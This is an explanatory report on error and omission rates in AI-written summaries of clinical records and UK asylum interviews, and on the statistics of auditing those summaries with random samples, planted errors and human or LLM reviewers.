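At Stanford, physicians received AI-written summaries every day and could edit or ignore them. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that the physicians noticed some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and generally rated the risk as low. Epocrates, a medical reference service, quotes the researchers as concluding that such tools can work in active clinical care "with minimal safety risk". The study's published title describes the safety outcomes as physician-reported, so that conclusion depends on how well the physicians noticed mistakes.

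AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a clinical note, also seem to omit information more often than they invent it. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that they most often left out the patient's social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms the patient had described. If the scribe's note is the only record of a visit, leaving out that the patient's lungs sounded clear removes the evidence that anyone listened to the lungs, even if the next doctor may not need that finding.

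### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarize its interviews with applicants. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more and contain the applicant's own account of the persecution they fled, so anything missing from the summary could be central to the claim.

The Home Office tested an AI summary tool in two eight-week pilots in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation does not give the total number of summaries or separate the inaccurate ones from the incomplete ones.

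Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, so the pilot couldn't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad one. Only 26 users answered the evaluation's survey, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

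All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group is a digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. Two members of Parliament helped it gather information over six months through parliamentary questions, letters to ministers and freedom of information requests.

The documents show that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. Summaries that failed or that someone had flagged went to a second review, where specialists failed 30 of 56. Since only 45 summaries were recorded as failing the first check, at least 11 of those 56 must have reached the second review without failing the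 first.

The failure rate depends on how the two reviews fit together, which the published accounts don't settle:

| Way of counting | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The second review overrules the first | 30 of 203 | 15% |
| Only the first review counts | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| Only the first review counts, without the 19 unexplained summaries | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| A failure at either review counts | 45 to 56 of 203 | 22% to 28% |

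Open Rights Group cites figures of 22% and 15% and describes them as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The group also noted that it was unclear what specialists had to find to fail a summary.

Illingworth quotes a rule that the Home Office disclosed in September 2026. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. The marking form has three other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. A summary can't fail because of a low relevance score.

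Suppose an applicant describes two arrests, one for attending a protest and one for converting to another religion, and the summary mentions only the protest arrest. Every sentence in the summary is consistent with the transcript. One specialist might fail it because it is no use for getting to know the case, while another might find it useful enough and pass it, even though it omits half the basis of the claim. The 45 failures therefore can't be treated as a count of omissions, and some of the 139 summaries that passed may have serious omissions.

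This also weakens the comparison with the pilot. In 2024, specialists could remove a summary for missing information alone. By 2026, a summary could fail for missing information only if the omission made the whole summary unhelpful, but it could also fail for being unhelpful in other ways. The tool may have become less accurate after the pilot, or the specialists may have applied a different standard.

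It is also unclear how the Home Office chose the 203 summaries. Open Rights Group calls the process dip sampling, which means checking a small selection, and says the ministry refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality. The failure rate is a reasonable estimate for the rest, within a margin of error, if staff picked cases at random, but it is probably too high if they picked cases that looked doubtful.

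Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries produced in those four months, or 203 of roughly 70,000. The ministry has not disclosed the total, so the estimate uses its average caseload of 17,515 cases a month and assumes one summary per case. If some of those cases had no interview to summarize, the specialists checked a larger share.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but the Home Office received only seven reports in those four months. Specialists who checked a sample of 203 summaries failed 45 of them. As Illingworth points out, voluntary reporting always misses problems, so the seven reports are weak evidence that the summaries are good. Caseworkers in the pilot also had trouble tracing statements back to the interview, because the designers had left out transcript references to keep the tool simple. Applicants are the most likely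 to notice a missing fact, but they aren't told about the tool and don't see the summary.

In its defence, the ministry says that trained caseworkers make every decision and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy documents. It told WIRED that it monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Caseworkers who also read the whole transcript could catch what the summary left out. Illingworth doubts that they do, since the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts. But knowing the outline of a case may help caseworkers read the transcript faster without skipping anything. The pilot can't show whether they read all of it, because caseworkers logged their own times and nobody measured how much they read.

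Outsiders have had little success getting more detail. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in June that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots because exemptions for policy-making and confidential information applied. The official inspector of borders and immigration has since asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up its list of inspections for next year.

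### Why these rates can't be ranked

Set side by side, the results look like a league table, but almost every column differs from row to row.

| Study | Who looked for errors | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | Two doctors comparing each summary with its note | Summaries with at least one error | 10% inaccuracy, 42% hallucination, 47% omission |
| Kahl and colleagues, Epic | Ten physicians writing comments | Errors they mentioned | 5 hallucinations and 46 omissions in 147 summaries |
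| Bodanki and colleagues, Epic | An automatic detector | Atomic claims | 11.79% flagged as hallucinations |
| Home Office, pilot | Specialists reading every summary | Summaries removed as inaccurate or incomplete | 9% |
| Home Office, after rollout | Specialists reading a small selection | Summaries failed as inconsistent or not useful | 22% at first review |

Whether a rate counts claims or summaries can reverse a comparison. The 11.79% hallucination rate for the Epic summaries in the preprint is a share of claims, while GPT-4's 42% is a share of summaries. The Epic summaries contained about 60 claims each, so the detector flagged about seven per summary. GPT-4's emergency summaries had 58 inaccuracies and hallucinations in total, or about 0.6 each. If errors in the Epic summaries were spread evenly and independently, only about one summary in 2,000 would have no flagged claims. Real errors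 tend to cluster, which would leave more summaries clean, but the share with at least one flagged claim is still likely to be far above 42%.

How thoroughly errors are searched for matters even more. The physicians who commented on Epic's summaries reported 5 hallucinations in 147 summaries, or 0.03 per summary. The detector's figure of seven is about 200 times as high, for a tool from the same company. The versions and hospitals may have differed, but it seems unlikely that the software itself varied that much. The physicians mentioned what they happened to notice, while the detector tested every claim and probably raised some false alarms. Omission counts show a similar gap. The physicians reported about 0.3 per summary, while Lin and colleagues had clinicians judge lists of candidate omissions in summaries by a different model and found as many as 5.6.

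Counting only errors above a threshold for harm can change the error rate just as much. Nearly half of GPT-4's 100 emergency summaries had an omission, but only two had one that the senior physician thought could cause permanent harm.

The models also date from different years. The emergency department study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Open Rights Group says the Home Office tools run on GPT-4o, although WIRED's report names GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to retire in January 2027. A newer model may do better or worse, and the move from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4 suggests that hallucinations and omissions don't necessarily decrease together.

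Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, because the same people applied the same rules to every summary. In the three medical studies that compared omissions with hallucinations, omissions were more common, except in GPT-3.5-turbo's emergency summaries. The margin was small for GPT-4's emergency summaries, though it widens if the filled-in blanks are excluded. It was large in the physicians' comments on Epic's tool. Even this result depends on how much the reviewers thought a summary should contain. If the emergency doctors had counted only omissions that could change a patient's treatment, hallucinations might have outnumbered them.

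## What a random sample of checks can prove

Few organisations can compare every AI summary with its source, so most check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. The strength of those conclusions depends mainly on how many summaries they check, how they choose the sample and how often reviewers miss errors.

### When every check is clean

Suppose a hospital picks 30 summaries at random, compares each with its source and finds nothing wrong. Some of the other summaries may still be faulty. If a share p of all summaries fail, one random summary passes with probability 1 − p, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

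(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 checks this gives 9.5%. The hospital can't rule out that nearly one summary in ten fails.

Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the approximation p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean checks | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
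| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper advised using the rule for samples of more than 30.

### When some checks fail

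If x of n random checks fail, the estimated failure rate is x/n, and a simple 95% interval is

x/n ± 1.96 × √[(x/n)(1 − x/n)/n]

The Home Office checked 203 summaries and found 45 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 0.222 and its standard error is √(0.222 × 0.778/203), or 0.029. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 22.2% ± 5.7 points, or 16.5% to 27.9%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples and low rates, gives 17.0% to 28.4%.

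The precision of a random sample depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of summaries checked. A random 203 out of 70,000 summaries would give almost the same interval as a random 203 out of 7,000. Open Rights Group criticised the ministry for checking only about 0.3% of summaries, but it matters much more whether the 203 were chosen at random and what counts as a failure. If only the 30 summaries that failed the second review count, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 11% to 20%.

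### Reviewers who miss errors

These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every failure. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how epidemiologists handle the same problem with imperfect medical tests. A test's sensitivity is the share of real cases it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. For summaries, the equivalent relationship is

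apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the failures the reviewer catches, and the second counts false alarms.

Suppose a reviewer checks 60 summaries and finds nothing wrong, but catches only 30% of failing summaries. The upper bound on the apparent rate is 4.9%. Ignoring false alarms, the apparent rate is 0.30 times the true rate, so the upper bound on the true rate is 4.9%/0.30, or 16%. A useful approximation is

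upper bound ≈ 3/(number of clean checks × sensitivity)

To get the bound back down to 5%, this reviewer would need about 200 clean checks instead of 60.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An auditor can estimate sensitivity by planting errors. She takes summaries she has already checked thoroughly, adds a false statement or deletes an important fact, and mixes them with ordinary summaries without telling the reviewer. The share of planted errors the reviewer finds is the estimated sensitivity. Software engineers in the 1970s also planted bugs in programs to estimate how many real bugs their testers had missed.

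Rearranging the formula for the apparent rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the reviewer finds 12 of 40 planted errors (a sensitivity of 0.30) and wrongly flags 2 of 40 sound summaries (a specificity of 0.95). She then flags 20 of 200 ordinary summaries, an apparent error rate of 10%. The corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.30 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.25, or 20%.

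This estimate is very uncertain. Its variance adds up the uncertainty in the apparent rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, then divides by the square of the denominator:

(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.20² × 0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.80² × 0.95 × 0.05/40)/0.25² = 0.0227

The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 50%. More than half of the variance comes from estimating the false alarm rate from only 40 sound summaries.

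The HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example has the same difficulty. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points. By their formula, about four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which other researchers had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

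The auditor can avoid much of this problem by having someone confirm every flag against the source. If 12 of the 20 flags are real, the confirmed rate is 6%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.30 gives 20% again. The interval narrows to between about 5% and 35% because the auditor no longer has to estimate false alarms. Omissions are harder to confirm than invented facts because doctors often disagree about them.

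The same correction works when the reviewer is an LLM judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, note that a judge can grade many outputs cheaply, but the precision of the corrected result is still limited by the number of human labels used to measure the judge's errors. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of outputs, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points required about 200 human labels. They recommend starting with about ten labels each for correct and incorrect answers, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

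Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer may easily notice a wrong name but overlook a missing qualification, so a test using only wrong names would overstate her sensitivity. Reviewers may also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

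Searching an image is different from comparing two texts, but if reviewers of summaries behave like people searching images, a test in which half the summaries contain planted errors will overstate the reviewers' sensitivity and make the corrected failure rate too low. Planting errors in only one summary in 20 would reduce this risk, but an auditor would then need 800 summaries to test a reviewer on 40 errors.

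### Checking a few sentences of each summary

Reviewers can save time by checking only part of each summary. If one of ten sentences is wrong and the reviewer checks three at random, she has a 30% chance of checking the wrong one. If two are wrong, she has a 53% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8)).

If a summary has one bad sentence, a perfect reader who checks three sentences in ten is therefore no more likely to find it than a reader who checks every sentence but misses 70% of errors. Sixty checks that find no errors again put the upper bound on the failure rate at 16%. If the first reader also misses 70% of the errors in the sentences she checks, her overall sensitivity is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and the upper bound rises to 54%.

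These figures apply only to unsupported statements. Checking three of the summary's sentences, or all ten, won't reveal an omission unless the reviewer happens to notice one while looking for support in the source.

### Sampling the source

To find omissions, a reviewer can instead pick sentences from the source at random and ask whether the summary should have included them. The hospital admissions studied for OmitEHR averaged about 580 sentences each. If only one sentence mentions the penicillin reaction and the reviewer reads 30, she has about a 5% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, she would have to read 551 of the 580 sentences.

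Hospital notes often repeat information, which improves the odds that a random sample will include it. If five sentences mention the reaction, a random sample of 30 sentences will include at least one of them 23% of the time. But a reviewer may not recognise an important sentence without its context. For example, she may not see why "Stopped yesterday" matters until she knows which drug the patient stopped taking.

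Sampling source sentences is more useful for estimating how often a system omits information than for checking a single summary. Suppose each summary leaves out 5.6 important sentences, the higher of the two counts in the OmitEHR review. Thirty random sentences from one record would include 0.29 of these omissions on average, so most summaries would look complete. Thirty from each of 100 records would turn up about 29 omissions in 3,000 sentences. That would be enough for a rough estimate of the omission rate, though most of the omissions would remain undiscovered.

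### Rare and clustered failures

A failure rate counts every failure equally, however serious. Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains an error that could seriously harm someone. If an organisation produces 70,000 summaries, 70 of them would contain such an error, but 300 random checks would have only a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of including at least one. A 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 checks if the reviewer catches every such error, or about 10,000 if the reviewer catches only 30% of them.

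Failures can also occur in groups, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If one clinic's note template confuses the model, many of that clinic's summaries will fail together. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n/[1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of summaries checked per clinic. The correlation r is 0 if summaries from the same clinic are no more alike than others, and 1 if they all pass or fail together. With 10 summaries from each of 20 clinics and r = 0.2, the effective sample size is 200/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71. If all 200 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 4% instead of 1.5%.

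The number of claims in a study can also be misleading. A physician used 295 claims to check the detector for Epic's summaries, but they came from only five summaries. If the correlation between claims in the same summary were as low as 0.1, the 295 claims would provide about as much information as 43 independent ones.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles clustering by resampling whole papers. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on the same scientific paper were similar, and corrected the results for the model's errors. They then drew 82 papers at random from their set of 82, allowing repeats, and kept all the relevant pairs from each paper together. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty range. An auditor could resample whole clinics or whole patient records in the same way.

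### Convenience samples and new models

The intervals above account only for chance variation in a random sample, not for the bias that can arise when staff choose a sample because it is easy to get. Suppose 80% of interview transcripts are short, with a failure rate of 5%, and 20% are long, with a failure rate of 40%. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. An auditor who checks only short transcripts will get an estimate near 5%, and checking more of them will narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to 12%.

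The Home Office chose the two units in its pilot because they were available, and according to its evaluation, they may not represent the others. Random selection is easy if the organisation keeps a list of all its summaries and has a computer pick from it. Checkers should not be able to replace a difficult case with an easier one.

A random sample describes only the system that produced the summaries. If a supplier replaces the model or an engineer rewrites the prompt, finding no failures in 300 checks of the old version places no statistical limit on the new version's failure rate.

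The correction for missed errors may stop working too, because reviewers may find one model's mistakes harder to catch than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with LLM judges on exam questions. He scored each judge by J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3.

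J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a low value greatly magnifies any mismatch. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before assuming the same correction fits both. For summaries, this means planting new errors after each major model change.

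### Setting a pass mark in advance

Factories have long used random checks to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the usual form, an (n, c) plan, in which inspectors check n random items and reject the batch if more than c are defective. The plan may reject a good batch, which is called the producer's risk, or accept a bad one, which is called the consumer's risk.

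An organisation can use the same method to decide whether a summarizer is good enough to deploy. The table gives the chance that a system passes, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Plan | True failure rate 1% | True failure rate 5% | True failure rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 checks, no failures allowed | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 60 checks, no failures allowed | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 125 checks, up to 2 failures allowed | 87% | 5% | under 0.1% |

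If a system must pass 60 checks with no failures, one with a 5% failure rate will rarely pass, but one with a 1% failure rate will also be rejected nearly half the time. Doubling the number of checks and allowing two failures gives about the same protection against bad systems and rejects far fewer good ones. NIST also describes plans that take a second sample only when the first result is unclear, so a decisive first result needs fewer checks.

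If a batch fails, inspectors can examine everything in it. Suppose a hospital divides its summaries into batches of 1,000 and uses the 60-check plan. If 5% of summaries are faulty, staff will read an average of 957 per batch. Very few faulty summaries will get through, but only because staff will have read nearly all the summaries. Even if only 1% are faulty, staff will read an average of 486 per batch.

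### Better audit designs

An auditor who knows which summaries could do the most harm can check more of them. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 summaries are for patients with severe allergies. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 15 of these, and even if all 15 were clean, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 18%. If the auditor instead checks 150 from the allergy group and 150 from the rest, clean results give an upper bound of about 2% for each group. The bound for the other patients would have been about 1% with the simple random sample. The auditor also has to weight the groups by their real sizes when estimating the overall failure rate, and this design won't help with dangers that nobody thought to group separately.

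Reading fewer cases more thoroughly can be as efficient as doing many quick checks. Suppose a quick check takes 5 minutes and catches 30% of errors, while a full comparison takes 15 minutes and catches 90%. In five hours, a reviewer can do 60 quick checks or 20 full ones. If all are clean, the upper bound is about 16% either way, because 60 × 0.3 and 20 × 0.9 are both 18. But only a full reading of the source gives the reviewer a good chance of finding omissions. However, 20 cases may include few of the hospital's clinics or types of patient.

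A second reviewer catches some of the errors the first one misses. If each catches 30% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If they find no errors in 60 summaries, the upper bound on the error rate is 9.5%, down from 16% with one reviewer. If each reviewer instead checked 60 different summaries and found no errors, the bound would be slightly lower, at 8.2%, for the same reviewing time.

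When two reviewers read the same summaries, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same. The first reviewer found 4 of the second's 10 errors, which suggests a sensitivity of 40%. The estimated total is then 12/0.40, or 30 errors, of which the two reviewers together found 18.

This estimate needs no planted errors, but it assumes that the reviewers work separately and that all errors are equally easy to find. If both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, their overlap will be too high and the estimated total too low. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cancers to the images did not improve detection over having two people screen them. Planting errors may therefore be more useful for measuring reviewers than for making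 them more alert.

An automatic detector can direct reviewers to the most suspicious summaries, but they should also read a random sample of those it did not flag. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 summaries. Reviewers read 100 flagged summaries and find 40 failures, then read 100 unflagged ones and find 2. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.8%. A simple random sample of 200 would have contained about 12 failures instead of 42, and its margin of error would have been 3.2 percentage points instead of 2.6. If the reviewers had read only flagged summaries, they could not have estimated the failures that the detector missed, which make up almost a third of the total.

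Another method uses the detector to adjust the result of a random sample. Fiedler gives the formula for one version, called PPI++:

estimate = failure rate in the sample + λ × (share flagged among unread summaries − share flagged in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the detector's flags track the reviewers' findings. If reviewers fail 12% of the sample, and the detector flags 15% of the sample but only 10% of the unread summaries, the sample probably contained more bad summaries than usual. With λ = 0.6, the estimate falls to 9%. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two models about as often as they should, even when the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates did badly. However, reviewers need to label a new sample for each model.

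Checking for omissions that the detector didn't flag takes a lot of work, because clinicians have to read whole records. A hospital that used OmitEHR could have clinicians judge its candidate omissions for most patients and read a small random set of records in full. Reading twenty full records would mean reading about 11,600 sentences. Even if clinicians found nothing important that the detector had missed in those twenty, it could still be missing something important in up to 14% of all records.

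## How well human reviewers catch errors in AI summaries

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to read each AI draft and correct it before it enters the patient's record. Doctors catch some kinds of error far more often than others. They also check the summary against their own memory, which a misleading summary can distort. The share of errors they miss also limits what an audit can prove.

### Emergency doctors editing AI drafts

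Yesil Science's *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department, which the researchers posted on medRxiv in October. They randomly assigned 153 children being discharged to two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from a standard template. For the other group, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor edited and signed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

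The errors were the model's own, not ones that the researchers had planted:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Removed by doctors | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Doctors removed 55% of these errors overall, but they removed far more of the additions than of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. With only 22 errors of each kind, the 95% intervals for the removal rates are wide, at 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. They don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, unless a few doctors or a few abbreviations account for most of the errors. Wrong expansions made up half of the errors in the drafts and 80% of those in the signed documents.

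A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easy to overlook because it fits the letters in the chart. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. A doctor who skims the draft sees a real diagnosis where one is expected, whereas an invented appointment matches nothing in the chart.

Even the 82% may overstate how many additions the doctors recognised as false, since a doctor might delete an unsupported sentence just to shorten the document. The doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts but left most of the wrong expansions in, so a hospital that judged the review by the amount of editing would have overrated it.

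The remaining errors seem to have done little harm. The researchers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood their instructions about equally well in both groups. But only 58 of those records began as AI drafts, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as 5%.

Yesil Science gives no figures for omissions. In Bedi and colleagues' small trial, clinicians who looked for omissions without software highlighted only about half of them. A doctor who is only tidying a draft before signing it might well find fewer.

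Doctors who know the patient notice some omissions. In a ten-week hospital trial reported by TechTarget, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI summaries. They flagged omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. These figures include only the errors the physicians noticed, so they don't give the share of all errors that physicians catch.

### When editing makes a draft worse

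Doctors can also remove good content from a draft. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then scored all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

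| | Written by hand | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes were better than the handwritten ones on every measure, but less complete and less correct than the drafts the physicians had started with. Cutting text for concision could explain the loss of completeness. It explains the lower correctness less easily, though that difference was only 0.07 points. A hospital can't assume that a signed note is at least as accurate as the draft.

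Automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes, may also weaken review. It could explain why trainee doctors at NYU Langone edited AI drafts less than human-written ones, even though the AI drafts were less accurate. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the senior physicians who reviewed the notes rated the AI drafts as more complete and about as concise and cohesive. A doctor can see those qualities in the draft but has to open the chart to find an inaccuracy.

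### Reviewing from memory

A doctor who has just treated a patient may check an AI summary from memory instead of opening the chart, and police officers may do the same when they edit AI reports of an incident they attended. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied how accurately AI systems summarize a video and how a misleading summary affects what viewers remember of the video.

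SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarized two animated clips five times each. Psychologists had already used the clips in memory research. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The main difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation.

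Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. The event lasts 25 seconds and the summaries had to be at least 300 words long, so lack of space can't explain the omission. On average the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and each contained 7 to 21 mistakes. Twelve added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra vehicles or pedestrians. According to one, the pedestrian never entered the road.

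These figures come from two short animations, two models and one prompt, so they are not a general error rate for AI summaries of video. But they show that a long, detailed summary can leave out the main event.

In the second part of the study, 328 people watched one of the clips. A day or two later they read a summary of it and took a memory test with two possible answers to each question. Some read a misleading summary, which the researchers had made by editing an AI summary to describe the wrong road sign, using text from other AI outputs. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all participants (96.6%) correctly remembered whether the clip took place by day or at night, so they had not forgotten the clip in general.

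The gap of 38.8 points combines the harm done by the misleading summaries with any help from the accurate ones. A simple model gives an idea of what may have happened. Suppose a share f of people answer from the summary, and the rest answer from their own memory with accuracy a:

accurate summary: f + (1 − f)a = 0.836

misleading summary: (1 − f)a = 0.448

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives f = 0.388, and a is then 0.73. On this model, about 39% of people followed the summary whether it was right or wrong, and the others remembered the sign correctly 73% of the time. The summary may have altered a correct memory in some of the people who followed it, while others may never have noticed the sign and believed what they read. Neither group could have corrected the summary from memory.

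The researchers told some participants that a person had written their summary and others that an AI had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the effect on memory was the same in both groups. The effect also didn't depend on how familiar participants were with AI or how much they trusted it.

Checking a summary from memory is less reliable than it seems, because the reviewer's memory is supposed to be independent of the summary, but reading the summary may already have changed it. The timing makes this worse. In 1978 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues ran experiments with slides of a car accident. As SmarterArticles recounts, misleading information distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than just after the event. A doctor who reads a draft and signs it straight away is in much the same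 position as the people misled just before the test.

The experiment provides less evidence about omissions. The researchers altered a detail that people easily confuse, and did not test whether someone who had watched the crash would notice that a summary left the crash out. Most people probably would, but a missing detail that they had barely registered, such as one allergy mentioned in a long consultation, could be much harder to notice.

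An earlier experiment also found a weaker effect. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Misleading chatbots had the strongest effect. The MIT Media Lab, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that the chatbots produced significantly more false memories than misleading text. The size of the effect for summaries may depend on which detail is wrong and how well people noticed it originally.

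### Reviewing with the source open

Participants in the crash experiment were asked to remember the clip rather than check the summary, and they could not watch the clip again, so their results don't show how well a reviewer would catch errors while looking at the source.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired participants' memory and changed their view of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Asking people to look actively for errors and showing them footage from an officer's body camera each largely reduced the harm.

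This suggests that people can resist a misleading summary if they look for mistakes or check the original evidence. But resisting a false detail is easier than finding every error in a document. The emergency doctors in the children's trial missed 16 of 22 wrong abbreviations, even though they could presumably consult the chart.

Reading order may also matter. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to judge four products from customer reviews and Amazon-style AI summaries. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

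Opinions about a dog leash can't be right or wrong the way a diagnosis can, so this is only indirect evidence about error checking. Still, it gives reviewers a reason to read the source before the summary. A doctor who writes down "penicillin" while reading the clinic note will know to look for the allergy in the summary. If she starts with a summary that omits the allergy, she will probably go to the note only to confirm what the summary says, and may not notice the omission.

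### Links from claims to the source

Some summarization tools link each statement to the passage it came from. NYU Langone added such links after its study. The hospital also planned a randomised trial of its summary tool's effect on note quality and charting time, but Becker's Hospital Review reports no test of whether the links help doctors find more errors.

Links should help most with unsupported additions. In the clinic summary, the statement about a normal oxygen level would have no link or a link to a line about something else, such as the patient's temperature. A reviewer who clicked would see the problem in seconds, but some reviewers might take the link as proof without clicking.

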